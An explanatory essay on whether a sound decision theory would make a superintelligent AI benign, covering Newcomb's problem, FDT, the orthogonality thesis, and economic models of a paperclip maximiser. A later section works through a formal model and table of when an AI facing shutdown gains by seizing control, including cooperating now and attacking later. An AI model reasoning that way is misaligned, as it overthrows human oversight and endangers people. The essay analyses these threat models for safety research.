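# Is a sound decision theory enough to make a powerful AI good for humans?

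## What a decision theory settles and what it leaves open

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it wants and what it believes. The subject goes back to Pascal and Bernoulli, and for most of its history the agents were people. AI safety researchers have taken it up because a machine could one day hold so much power that how it chooses would matter to everyone. Some people think a very capable machine with the right decision theory would see reasons to cooperate, keep bargains or trade with humans, and so would treat them tolerably well whatever its own goals were.

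The usual test case is the paperclip maximiser, an imagined machine whose only goal is to maximise the number of paperclips. Will Eden suggested on Twitter, as others had before him, that such a machine might leave humanity some stars for reasons of game theory. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute replied in 2022 that the machine would keep the stars because it could turn them into paperclips.

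### Goals, beliefs and the rule

Any choice combines a utility function, beliefs and a decision rule. The utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Beliefs assign probabilities. The decision rule uses both to pick one of the available acts. When a woman decides whether to carry an umbrella, her dislike of getting wet is part of her utility function, and the forecast is part of her beliefs. If she came to enjoy the rain, she would leave the umbrella at home under the same rule and forecast.

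The leading decision theories share a formula for the last step. The agent picks the act *a* with the highest expected utility:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*a* → *o*) × U(*o*)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*. U(*o*) is how much the agent values *o*, and P(*a* → *o*) is the probability of *o* in the hypothetical situation where the agent does *a*. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) puts three theories into this form and shows that they differ only in how the agent works out P(*a* → *o*).

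Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses the ordinary conditional probability, P(*o* | *a*). For each act *a*, the agent supposes it has just learned that it did *a* and updates all its beliefs. It then picks the act with the highest expected utility under the updated beliefs.

Causal decision theory (CDT) uses P(*o* | do(*a*)), in the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation. The agent sets its act to *a* in its model of the world, recalculates whatever that act would cause, and leaves the rest unchanged.

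Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares propose, intervenes on the reasoning behind an act rather than on the act itself. The agent treats itself as running a fixed procedure, supposes that the procedure outputs *a*, and recalculates everything that depends on that output, including other runs of the same procedure and other people's predictions of it.

The utility term U(*o*) is the same in all three. An agent that switches from CDT to FDT changes its view of what follows from its acts, but not what it wants. Conversely, Soares and Fallenstein argue in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2014) that a machine with the right preferences can still choose badly if it weighs its options by the wrong hypotheticals.

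### Newcomb's problem

In ordinary life the three theories almost always agree, because an act is evidence about the outcome only through what it causes. They can recommend different acts when somebody has predicted what the person will do. The classic case is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969.

An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor studied the agent beforehand and put the million in the opaque box only if she expected the agent to one-box. The contents can no longer change.

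Suppose the predictor is right with probability R, whichever choice the agent makes. An agent following EDT calculates:

- one box: R × $1,000,000
- both boxes: (1 − R) × $1,001,000 + R × $1,000 = $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000

One-boxing comes out ahead when R × 1,000,000 > 1,000 + (1 − R) × 1,000,000, which simplifies to 2,000,000 × R > 1,001,000, or R > 0.5005. The break-even point is thus a predictor who is right 50.05 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent, one-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000. The statistician Radford Neal (2026) sets out the same derivation in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* and notes that Nozick expected everybody to take both boxes if the predictor were right only 60 per cent of the time. At that accuracy, the formula gives $600,000 for one-boxing and $401,000 for two-boxing. The threshold is so close to 50 per cent because the large prize is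 a thousand times the small one. If it were only ten times as large, the predictor would need to be right more than 55 per cent of the time.

An agent following CDT instead assigns the same probability, *p*, to the opaque box being full whether it takes one box or two, because its choice cannot alter what is already inside. One-boxing is then worth *p* × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, whatever the value of *p* and however good the predictor is. The agent therefore takes both boxes. A good predictor will usually have foreseen this and left the opaque box empty, so the agent gets only $1,000.

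An agent following FDT takes one box. The predictor has a model of the agent's procedure, so when the agent supposes that its procedure outputs "one box", it supposes that the model did the same. It gets the same expected payoffs as EDT, $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for two, but by different reasoning.

Another puzzle, the smoking lesion, shows the difference. In it, smoking is harmless, but a hidden lesion makes people both fond of smoking and likely to die of cancer. An agent following the standard version of EDT doesn't smoke, because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. Agents following CDT or FDT smoke. Smoking doesn't cause the lesion, and the lesion contains no model of the agent's reasoning, so neither agent treats the lesion as depending on its choice.

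### Copies, predictions and policies

FDT extends CDT by also taking account of logical dependence, which links two choices that result from the same or related reasoning even though neither causes the other. For example, two copies of one program running on the same input in sealed rooms print the same output, though no signal passes between them. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe likewise both show 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048. If the program is deciding how to act, both copies make the same decision.

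Such copies would cooperate with each other under FDT even in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both lose if both defect. Soares and Fallenstein point out that each copy gives no weight to the other's payoff. It cooperates because the two moves must match and it earns more when both cooperate than when both defect, so its cooperation does not show good will.

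Dependence also comes in degrees. A prediction based on a slightly faulty model of the agent still depends on the agent's choice, but less strongly. A coincidental match involves no dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of two calculators, one in Paris and one in Tokyo, that both happen to be pink. Buying a green one in Paris instead would leave the one in Tokyo pink.

Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, combines logical dependence with a change in what the agent chooses. The agent chooses a policy, a full list of what to do after each possible observation, rather than a single act. It picks the policy that looks best before any observation, then does what that policy prescribes for what it actually observes. *Another attempt to explain UDT*, an informal introduction, summarizes the idea as "You're all your copies at once." Suppose that both of Newcomb's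 boxes are transparent, and that the predictor puts the million in the larger one only if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both full. An agent following CDT or EDT would take both boxes if it saw them full, so it rarely sees them full. An agent following UDT has the policy of leaving the $1,000, and it nearly always finds the million. It would even pay in counterfactual mugging, a puzzle in which paying only benefits the agent in a world where a coin fell the other way.

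FDT agents ignore their observations in the same way. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) describe FDT as a version of CDT in which the agent chooses a policy instead of an act and reasons about logical causes instead of physical ones. The label logical decision theory (LDT) covers FDT, UDT and the finished theory that their developers hope to reach.

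| | Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion | Newcomb's problem, both boxes transparent and full |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | one box | refrain | both boxes |
| CDT | both boxes | smoke | both boxes |
| FDT | one box | smoke | one box |

### The gap over logical counterfactuals

Nobody has finished that theory. To weigh its options, an FDT agent has to suppose, for each option, that its decision procedure outputs that option. But the procedure is a fixed mathematical function, so it has only one output for a given input. Any other output would be a contradiction, as it would be if 6,288 + 1,048 were not 7,336. A statement about what would be true if such a mathematical falsehood were true is called a logical counterfactual, and there is no agreed account of which logical counterfactuals are correct. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that this is the main drawback of FDT compared with CDT. Their equation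 requires a map of what depends on the procedure's output, and they have no general method for drawing one.

Soares and Fallenstein examined two ways to make the idea exact. One is to draw the map as a graph, with a node for the agent's algorithm. The agent must then recognise its algorithm wherever it runs, even in another programming language or in scrambled code. It must also work out how the node affects an opponent who matches the agent's move only 80 per cent of the time.

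The other way, which needs no graph, is for the agent to search for formal proofs of statements such as "if the algorithm outputs this policy, the result is that", and adopt the policy with the best provable result. This goes wrong even for very simple programs. For example, suppose a program always outputs Low, in a setting where High would earn 3, Medium 2 and Low 1. "The program outputs Medium" is provably false, and in standard logic anything follows from a falsehood, so there is a valid proof that if the program outputs Medium, it earns 3. The search may then return Medium as the best policy. An agent that runs the search on its own algorithm avoids this particular problem, but the method still works poorly wherever chance plays a part.

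In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, published in the *Journal of Philosophy*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) wrote that a full version of FDT would still need a theory of logical counterfactuals and of how similar two algorithms are. Critics doubt that such a theory is possible. In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) sees nothing that could determine whether changing the output of one version of a language model would also change the output of the next. The essay also repeats an example from the philosopher William MacAskill, in which a foreign calculator shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one does not. The two calculators run the same algorithm if the foreign sign means "positive", but different algorithms if it means "negative". MacAskill concludes that no objective fact determines which physical processes share an algorithm.

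Defenders of FDT reply first that CDT needs impossible suppositions too, since its agents imagine a different act while holding their own decision function fixed. Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who refereed the FDT paper for a journal, denies this in *On Functional Decision Theory*, arguing that a CDT agent who imagines taking one box can also imagine its decision function outputting "one box". Defenders also reply that the difficulty is technical. They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if some open conjecture were false, and that people often have a fair sense of how others predict them. This makes FDT's verdicts credible for exact copies and for predictors who work from a detailed model. It gives much less guidance about two minds that reason only somewhat alike, and a human and a machine far cleverer than any human would reason somewhat alike at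 best.

### Which theory is right

Philosophers have not agreed on an answer to Newcomb's problem, let alone on a decision theory. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* reports that 31 per cent of the philosophers surveyed favoured taking one box and 39 per cent favoured taking both. Among the 48 decision theorists in the sample, 21 per cent favoured one box and 73 per cent both. Neal (2026) counts fifty-seven years of debate without a consensus. Sjölander's *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) also finds no consensus and proposes a new theory, "personal decision theory", in which agents maximise their own estimate of what each act would bring them in particular. The machine-learning paper *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) argues that both CDT and EDT misdescribe the causal structure of Newcomb's problem.

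Neal defends CDT by asking how a predictor could work. The predictor might sort people into categories, such as philosophy graduate students, and predict whatever most people in a category do. This method needs no exotic technology and could be right more than 50.05 per cent of the time. Neal thinks a person facing such a predictor should clearly take both boxes. The example also raises a problem for FDT, because the predictor has no model of anyone's reasoning. If FDT agents take both boxes, they can no longer claim to end up richer than CDT agents, and if they take one, they must suppose that their choice changes what earlier participants did. Neal believes near-perfect prediction, by contrast, would require simulating the person's thoughts. If the simulation is conscious, the person cannot tell whether she is the original or the simulation. CDT then also favours taking one box, because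 a simulated choice to do so causes the predictor to fill it.

MacAskill's Bomb case is a harder challenge for FDT. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and Right is empty but costs $100. A long-dead predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion cases, put the bomb in Left because she expected the agent to take Right, and she left a note explaining this. An FDT agent takes Left and burns to death. Agents who would take Left almost never find a bomb there, so their policy almost always saves them $100. Bentham's Bulldog still finds the act absurd, because the agent can see the bomb. Much of the disagreement is about whether to judge the rationality of acts at the moment of choice or of policies across all the situations an agent might have faced.

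*Decision Theory Anti-realism*, an older blog post, takes this as a sign that "best" has no single meaning. Two-boxing would earn more if a miracle overrode an agent's nature at the moment of choice, but actual one-boxers earn more than actual two-boxers. For someone writing an agent's code, the post adds, the useful comparison is between programs. That may explain part of the split in opinion. Bentham's Bulldog counts no academic decision theorist who accepts FDT, while a commenter on the LessWrong copy of the essay replies that many philosophers at AI companies and independent research organisations accept some form of it.

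### Two senses of benign

This disagreement need not defeat the hope that a sound decision theory would make a powerful AI benign, because the hope is conditional. It supposes that some decision theory is correct and that the AI follows it without error. The outcome hoped for depends on what "benign" means. An AI is benign in the strong sense if it uses its power for human good, and in the weak sense if it leaves humans alive with at least a small share of resources. An AI that turned every galaxy but one into paperclips, and left the people in the last one in peace, would be benign only in the weak sense.

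The sufficiency claim then has two versions:

- Strong: whatever its utility function, an agent far more capable than humanity that chooses by the correct decision theory will use its power for human good.
- Weak: whatever its utility function, such an agent will leave humans alive with at least a small share of resources.

Both versions cover every possible utility function, so one counterexample would refute either. A weaker claim, about most of the goals an AI is likely to end up with, could still be true despite a counterexample, but anyone defending it would have to say which goals those are.

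The expected-utility formula shows when the claim would be true of a paperclip maximiser. Let *c* be the number of paperclips the machine could make from the humans' share of resources, and *g* the number it expects to gain elsewhere by sparing them. It spares them only if *g* is greater than *c*. Under CDT, *g* counts only the paperclips that sparing the humans would cause. Under LDT, it can also count paperclips that depend logically on the machine's choice, such as those made by copies, predictors, or trading partners it will never meet. A better decision theory can therefore raise *g*, provided that another agent is willing and able to supply paperclips in return. The weak claim requires the machine to gain more paperclips than it could make from a small share of resources. The strong claim requires a gain large enough that promoting human good yields more paperclips than any other use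 of everything the machine controls.

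## A paperclip maximiser that reasons without error

A paperclip maximiser that reasons without error has beliefs that fit its evidence, follows the correct decision theory, whichever that turns out to be, and never miscalculates. None of this gives it a reason to care about people, which is the basic argument against the claim that a sound decision theory is enough to make a powerful AI good for humans.

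### One rule, two utility functions

CDT, EDT and FDT all take an agent's utilities as given. The agent's preferences must be consistent enough for numbers to represent them (a later section covers agents with incomplete preferences), but always wanting more paperclips is completely consistent.

Suppose two machines, Clip and Guard, face the same decision. A town of 1,000 people stands on a seam of iron ore. Mining under the town would kill everyone in it and yield steel for 10 million paperclips with probability 0.9 and nothing with probability 0.1. Mining around the town would certainly yield steel for 4 million paperclips and harm nobody. Clip's utility is the number of paperclips made, and Guard's is the number of townspeople who survive. Both follow the same decision rule and assign the same probabilities.

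| Act | Expected utility for Clip | Expected utility for Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Mine under the town | 0.9 × 10,000,000 = 9,000,000 | 0 |
| Mine around the town | 4,000,000 | 1,000 |

Clip mines under the town, while Guard mines around it. Nobody is predicting either machine and neither has copies, so all three theories assign the same probabilities here, and switching Clip from one theory to another would not save the town.

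The example generalises because every utility function U has an opposite, −U, which reverses all its rankings. If two agents with opposite utility functions choose between the same two acts and assign the same probabilities, they choose differently unless they are indifferent. So if the rule leads one of them to spare the town, it leads the other to destroy it. Their probabilities may differ, however, because a predictor who can read an agent's utility function may treat the two agents differently. Other people's responses could therefore still make it worthwhile for Clip to spare humans, but the rule by itself does not.

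A critic can answer that rationality involves more than following such a rule, and that a fully rational agent would not keep a goal like Clip's.

### The orthogonality thesis

The standard statement of the opposing view is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, from *The Superintelligent Will* (2012): "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake, rather than as a means to something else. In other words, an agent could in principle have almost any final goal, however intelligent it is. Bostrom allows for a few exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent agent that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

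Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to achieve ends. He avoids the word "rationality" because some philosophers use it for something more demanding. Derek Parfit, for example, imagined a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday, so he would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on any other day. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side, since the man could still be a superb planner, and planning ability is what matters for predicting what a powerful machine will do.

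*General purpose intelligence arguing the orthogonality thesis* defends a narrower version in three steps. First, superintelligent agents with almost any goal can exist, both as physical machines and as mathematical ideals such as AIXI, a model agent with unlimited computing power that maximises whatever reward it receives. Second, if humans can build machines of human-level intelligence, they can give them an extremely wide range of goals. Third, the same then holds for any superintelligence that humans could build, directly or indirectly.

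*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objects that arguments like Bostrom's show only that logic and physics rule out almost no pairing of intelligence and motivation, not that a dangerous pairing is likely. That is a fair complaint about forecasts of AI risk, but the claim that a sound decision theory is enough still fails if even one bad pairing is possible.

### Could the machine think better of its goal?

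Müller and Cannon (2021) argue in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that the usual case for AI risk relies on two different meanings of "intelligence". One premise is that a superintelligent machine would escape human control. They think this requires a greater degree of the general intelligence that humans have. The other premise is the orthogonality thesis, which they accept only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to reach a given goal. People can reflect on their goals and revise them, so a machine with greater general intelligence should be able to as well.

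Müller and Cannon's example is a vastly improved version of the Go-playing program AlphaGo. On the usual view, it could work out that it might win by robbing a bank and bribing its opponent, or that it cannot win if somebody switches it off, but it would never conclude that some things are more important than winning at Go. They find this limit arbitrary. If the program can think about banks and off switches, they see no reason why it could not also think about its own goal.

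In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Olle Häggström agrees that a paperclip maximiser could think about its goal, but argues that it would need a standard for comparing goals, and the standard it has is its present goal. If something prompted it to consider preserving ecosystems instead, it would compare the two goals by how many paperclips each would lead to, and would usually keep the one it has. Bostrom calls this tendency to protect one's final goals "goal-content integrity".

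Häggström adds that a more intelligent machine is also better at rejecting falsehoods, such as the claim that the moon is made of green cheese. Müller and Cannon suggest that such a machine ought to realise that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal. But for a machine that values only wins at Go, killing everyone without changing the number of wins has zero utility.

In one exception that Häggström imagines, a stronger machine orders the maximiser to adopt ecosystem preservation as its goal. The stronger machine will smash the maximiser and destroy every paperclip it finds if the maximiser refuses, but will maintain a mountain of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it obeys. The maximiser rewrites its goal because doing so leads to more paperclips. Häggström notes that this works under CDT and EDT but apparently not under FDT, which is appealing partly because it resists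 blackmail. In this case, the more sophisticated decision theory makes the machine harder to convert to a better goal.

Humans sometimes change what they fundamentally care about, which may seem to count against Häggström. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, the philosopher Leonard Dung suggests in reply that a machine's final goal may be more like the human drive to breathe or eat, which nobody revises on reflection. He also points to reinforcement learning, in which designers can train a system to excel at maximising almost any reward they specify, including a pointless one. Some game-playing programs have learned to move in circles indefinitely because doing so collected points.

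Dung leaves open whether the broad abilities of a superintelligence could also develop under almost any reward. The philosopher Peter Railton, citing cognitive deficits in psychopaths, has argued that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations may depend on each other. If so, very capable machines would tend to have better goals. But his claim is about how minds develop, and he does not say that an immoral superintelligence is impossible.

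### Moral facts that motivate

Häggström's reply assumes that the machine has no standard apart from its own goal, which he admits is partly circular. Objective moral truths could supply another standard, but they would reform a paperclip maximiser only if three conditions held, which Häggström calls the Moral Realism Tall Order. Moral truths must exist independently of anyone's opinion (moral realism), any sufficiently intelligent agent must be able to discover them (which he calls cognitivism), and any such agent that knows them must act on them (internalism).

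Two of these views have substantial support. Dung reports that in the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 65 per cent of metaethicists accepted or leaned towards realism and 41 per cent towards internalism. He adds that realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so fewer philosophers hold both views than one might expect from these figures.

Internalism, the view that nobody sincerely judges an act to be right without feeling some motivation to do it, is the premise that would change the machine's behaviour. Without it, the machine could know that killing people is wrong, write excellent ethics papers, and still kill people, because the knowledge has no bearing on making paperclips. Dung argues that even a strong internalism would not stop it. Internalists say that a professor of ethics who is unmoved by morality uses moral words without making genuine moral judgements, and they could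 say the same of a machine that calls killing wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips. Many internalists also accept weaker versions, in which the link between judgement and motivation holds only for psychologically normal or practically rational agents, or in which other desires can outweigh the moral one.

Bostrom likewise argues that the orthogonality thesis could hold even if moral facts motivate everyone who fully grasps them, because a machine might plan brilliantly and still lack whatever faculty a full grasp of morality requires.

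The sufficiency claim credits decision theory with making the machine good. If the Tall Order were true after all, moral facts would do that instead, by replacing the machine's utility function and leaving its decision rule unchanged. Humans might not benefit, either. Häggström cites a possibility from Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence*: if the true morality says to maximise pleasure, a moral machine should convert all matter into whatever produces pleasure most efficiently. Human brains are not the most efficient way to produce it, so the machine would kill everyone. As a compromise, Bostrom suggested reserving the Milky Way for humans and giving up the other hundred billion galaxies to the machine's project, which would be benign in the weak sense.

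### Does acting at all commit an agent to morality?

Followers of Kant look for the missing standard in agency itself. In *The Sources of Normativity*, Christine Korsgaard asks what gives morality its authority, particularly when its demands are hard. According to *Reassessing the foundation of Korsgaard's approach to ethics*, she holds that an agent acts morally if and only if it acts autonomously, on principles it has given itself. She argues from what no agent can avoid doing. Roughly, she says that people act for reasons that come from how they see themselves, for instance as parents or citizens, and that these roles bind them only because a reflective creature needs some such identity to act. She concludes that anyone who acts already values their own humanity, meaning their capacity to choose ends on reflection, and that because reasons are by nature shareable, they must value humanity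 in others too.

Alan Gewirth reached a similar conclusion in *Reason and Morality* (1978). An agent that pursues a purpose regards that purpose as good. It cannot pursue anything without freedom and a basic level of well-being, so it must claim a right to both. Its only ground for the claim is that it is an agent with purposes, so to be consistent it must grant the same right to every other agent.

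These arguments would defeat the orthogonality thesis for any machine that counts as an agent in their sense. But both depend on a step from what the agent needs to what others can claim from it. In Gewirth's argument, the agent takes that step by claiming a right to what it needs. A paperclip maximiser needs its factories and will stop people from dismantling them, but it needn't think that anybody *ought* to leave them alone. If it doesn't think this, consistency only requires it to accept that every agent needs freedom to pursue its goals. It can accept this about humans and still have no reason to help them, because helping them wouldn't produce more paperclips.

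The machine can resist Korsgaard's argument by declining to treat reasons as shareable. The prospect of more paperclips motivates the maximiser but not a human, and neither is making a logical mistake. *Superintelligence as superethical* (Petersen, 2016) repeats a similar objection to Korsgaard from the philosopher Allan Gibbard, that it seems possible for a thoroughly coherent Caligula to devote himself to maximising suffering.

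FDT has a limited resemblance to Kantian ethics. An FDT agent asks what would follow if everyone running its procedure chose as it does, but it considers only the choices that depend on its own, and it ranks the results by its own utility function.

### Learning what a paperclip is

Petersen thinks there is a better route from intelligence to ethics, which begins with the goal of making paperclips. This goal is vague. It leaves open whether to count staples, paperclips too small to hold paper, simulated paperclips, or objects that look like ordinary paperclips but will never hold paper because the machine has used up all the paper and people. Programmers cannot settle every such question in advance, so the machine must learn what its final goal is.

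This raises a puzzle, which Petersen traces to David Hume. Learning requires a standard of correctness, and whatever standard the machine uses to correct its final goal looks like its real final goal. *Machines learning values* (Petersen 2020) still lists this among the main philosophical problems for machines that learn values. In the earlier paper, Petersen answers that the standard could be coherence. The machine would look for the version of its goal that fits best with everything else it believes and wants. He thinks people do something similar when they work out what they really want from life.

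The remaining steps of Petersen's argument start from the claim that a coherent agent has to cooperate with its future selves. The philosopher Sharon Street describes a woman, Hortense, who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays, an indifference that Parfit imagined. Hortense books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save on anaesthetic, but she knows she will try to cancel when the day comes, so she has to consider hiring thugs to drag her there. Petersen thinks she is scarcely a single agent. He argues that for software that can copy and rewrite itself, there is no sharp line between a future self and a descendant, so a coherent machine will aim its successors at its own goals. It will also recognise that its predecessors, including its human designers, aimed it at theirs, and will therefore interpret "paperclips" as they meant it. Since there is no sharp line between the designers' goals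 and other people's either, the machine ends up seeking coherence among everyone's goals, which Petersen thinks is roughly what ethical reasoning is.

The argument depends on the premise that a machine must defer to its predecessors. Bostrom's goal-content integrity doesn't support this premise, because it concerns only the agent's future. A paperclip maximiser has reason to ensure that its successors share its goal, because they will then make more paperclips. It gets no such benefit from adopting the goals of whoever built it. Similarly, evolution shaped humans to leave descendants, but people who understand this still use contraception.

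Designers could build a machine that treats their intentions as the standard for its own goal, but its good behaviour would then come from having a goal that refers to human wishes. Petersen also concedes that a simple, exactly specified goal, such as making objects of a given alloy and shape, might need no learning, in which case "we would still be in serious trouble". He puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30 per cent.

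### When trade pays better than theft

A machine with no concern for people might still treat them well because doing so benefits it. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) argues that cooperation depends on how actors respond to one another, and that greater capability alone does not produce it. In one of its scenarios, rival AI booking systems make phantom reservations to secure tables for their users. Restaurants respond by overbooking, and tables sit empty in fully booked restaurants, even though every system has done its own job flawlessly.

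For a paperclip maximiser, the relevant responses are those that change the number of paperclips. Two economic models work out when ordinary causal incentives are enough. (Acausal reasons to spare humans, such as the possibility that the machine is in a simulation, come later.)

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2026) imagines a paperclip maximiser with no concern for human welfare. Humans own the zinc it needs for its paperclips. If they can punish theft, and would lose less by punishing it than by allowing it, the machine trades with them. Thompson then supposes that the machine is too strong to punish. If people can flee to rival machines, each machine has a reason to take less, so that the people who produce for it don't leave.

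With nowhere to flee, humans depend on the machine's patience. Suppose it can steal everything now, gaining S, after which discouraged humans produce only enough for it to take *s* in each later period. Or it can tax them at a level that keeps them working, and gain T in every period. If the machine values each period at δ times the one before, taxing is at least as good when

T / (1 − δ) ≥ S + δ*s* / (1 − δ)

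which simplifies to δ ≥ (S − T) / (S − *s*). With illustrative values of 100 for S, 30 for T and 5 for *s*, the threshold is 70/95, or about 0.74. At δ = 0.8, taxing is worth 150 and stealing 120. At δ = 0.5, taxing is worth 60 and stealing 105. The same machine governs in the first case and plunders in the second. Thompson expects a machine without a natural lifespan to be patient, and warns that deliberately making AIs short-sighted could backfire.

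In his bleakest case, the machine has only one opportunity to take anything. Humans move first, producing either a large surplus of zinc for trade or only enough to subsist. The machine then steals, trades or ignores them. The table shows the machine's payoffs, again with illustrative numbers.

| Humans produce | Machine steals | Machine trades | Machine ignores them |
|---|---|---|---|
| A surplus for trade | 100 | 60 | 40 |
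| Only for subsistence | 5 | 60 × β | 40 |

Humans foresee that the machine will steal any surplus, so they produce only enough for subsistence, which leaves almost nothing to steal. To get more zinc, the machine has to pay in advance and wait for humans to make it, because it can't steal goods that don't exist yet. The wait reduces the value of the trade from 60 to 60 × β. Ignoring humans is worth 40, so paying in advance is at least as good when β is at least two thirds. A more impatient machine leaves humans alone at subsistence level. Thompson adapted the idea from Peter Leeson's study of banditry in late precolonial west central Africa.

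The result depends heavily on which options the machine has. Thompson does not let it take back its payment once the zinc exists. More importantly, Thompson lets it seize what humans produce but not the land they live on or the energy they use. Suppose it could also clear humans away and mine their land, for a payoff of 70. Even a very patient machine, with β = 0.9, gets only 54 from trade, so it would clear the land.

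Thompson answers part of this worry with comparative advantage. Even if the machine is better than humans at everything, it may gain more by using its computing power on other tasks and leaving the zinc to them. But this only shows that trading with humans beats doing without them while they keep their land and energy, not that it beats replacing them with machines that put the same land and energy to better use. In his conclusion, Thompson considers a machine that needs nothing from humans. He suggests that they could bribe it to limit the damage, but it is hard to see what they could offer it.

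Even if catastrophe is avoided in this model, the outcome can still be very bad. Thompson points out that the same logic applies to enslavement. A patient slave owner would provide food, healthcare and education as long as they raised the slaves' output.

### When takeover pays

The second model concerns a machine that humans can still switch off. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, supposes that it earns a reward of 1 in each period it runs, and that humans shut it down with probability *p* in each period. It discounts the future by a factor γ, which plays the same role as Thompson's δ. If it cooperates indefinitely, its expected reward is

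1 + γ(1 − *p*) + γ²(1 − *p*)² + … = 1 / (1 − γ(1 − *p*))

Alternatively, it can seize control at once. It then pays a cost C, forgoes the current period's reward, and runs for ever without risk, which is worth −C + γ / (1 − γ). Saklakov calls the difference between the two values the confrontation incentive:

Δ = −C + γ / (1 − γ) − 1 / (1 − γ(1 − *p*))

The machine seizes control if Δ is positive. Most of the cases below come from Saklakov, but the one with a shutdown risk of 0.0001 applies his formula to a machine that humans almost never switch off.

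| Patience (γ) | Shutdown risk per period (*p*) | Cost of takeover (C) | Δ | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1 | +47.75 | seize control |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 50 | −1.25 | cooperate |
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0 | −0.02 | cooperate |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 3 | +0.74 | seize control |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 5 | −1.26 | cooperate |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.33 | cooperate |

The first three rows describe one agent, whose goal, patience and decision rule stay the same. It attacks when it would lose little by taking over and shutdown is a real danger. It cooperates when it would lose a lot by taking over, or when humans are very unlikely to switch it off. If it would lose nothing by taking over, it attacks whenever γ is greater than 1 / (1 + √*p*). With a shutdown risk of 1 per cent, that threshold is about 0.91.

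Saklakov assumes that takeover always succeeds, which makes attacking look better than it might be. If a failed attempt ends in shutdown, the machine in the first row attacks only if its chance of success is at least about 52 per cent. This gives humans limited protection, because a machine that expects to grow stronger can cooperate now and attack later. By the same arithmetic, if takeover is certain to succeed but the machine would earn less without human help, it attacks only if it would keep at least 52 per cent of its reward.

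In another respect, the model may understate the benefit of attacking. The machine's only motive is to avoid shutdown, and its reward per period never rises. A paperclip maximiser would also want the resources that humans control. If takeover doubled its reward per period, a machine with γ = 0.99 would accept a loss of up to 98 units of reward to seize control, even if humans were certain never to switch it off.

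Patience makes Thompson's machine gentler, because the machine already dominates and its future income comes from human work. But patience makes Saklakov's machine more dangerous, because that machine could lose its future to human control. The same patient machine could behave in both ways, first seizing power and then taxing the humans who survive.

Saklakov also considers how humans would respond if they knew the machine's incentives. If Δ is zero or positive, they cannot safely trust the machine and do better to shut it down first. The machine expects this, so peace is unstable. If Δ is negative, peace can last because neither side gains by striking. An aligned machine meets this condition because it counts harm to humans as an enormous loss, which Saklakov represents by making C extremely large and leaving the rest of the formula unchanged.

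## A one-shot prisoner's dilemma between a human and a superintelligence

A machine that gains nothing from people through ordinary cause and effect might still have a reason to cooperate with them if its choice and theirs were linked in some other way. The standard test of this idea is the prisoner's dilemma. According to Hofstadter's *The Prisoner's Dilemma, Computer Tournaments and the Evolution of Cooperation* (1983), Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood of the RAND Corporation discovered it in 1950, and Albert Tucker named it in the first article on the subject.

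In the usual story, the police hold two accomplices in separate cells, and each faces a year in prison. A prisoner who testifies takes one year off his own sentence and adds two to his partner's. Each serves one year if both stay silent (cooperate) and two years if both testify (defect). Yet each prisoner serves a year less by testifying, whatever the other does. The game is one-shot, meaning it is played only once, so neither can reward or punish the other later.

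Game theorists usually replace the years with points. The table shows what a player earns.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Player defects | 5 | 1 |

An agent following CDT assigns some probability *p* to the other player cooperating and holds it fixed. Its expected score is then 3*p* if it cooperates and 1 + 4*p* if it defects, so it always defects. Two such agents get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

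### Superrationality

Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, thought that the players should cooperate. Economists and game theorists already defined rationality in a way that implies defecting, so he called his alternative "superrationality" and explored it in columns such as *Dilemmas for Superrational Thinkers, Leading Up to a Luring Lottery* (1983). A superrational player assumes that the other players are superrational too, and that superrational players facing the same problem choose the same strategy. The players then get either 3 points each for cooperating or 1 point each for defecting, so a superrational player cooperates. Hofstadter hoped that the United States and the Soviet Union would recognise the same symmetry in their standoff.

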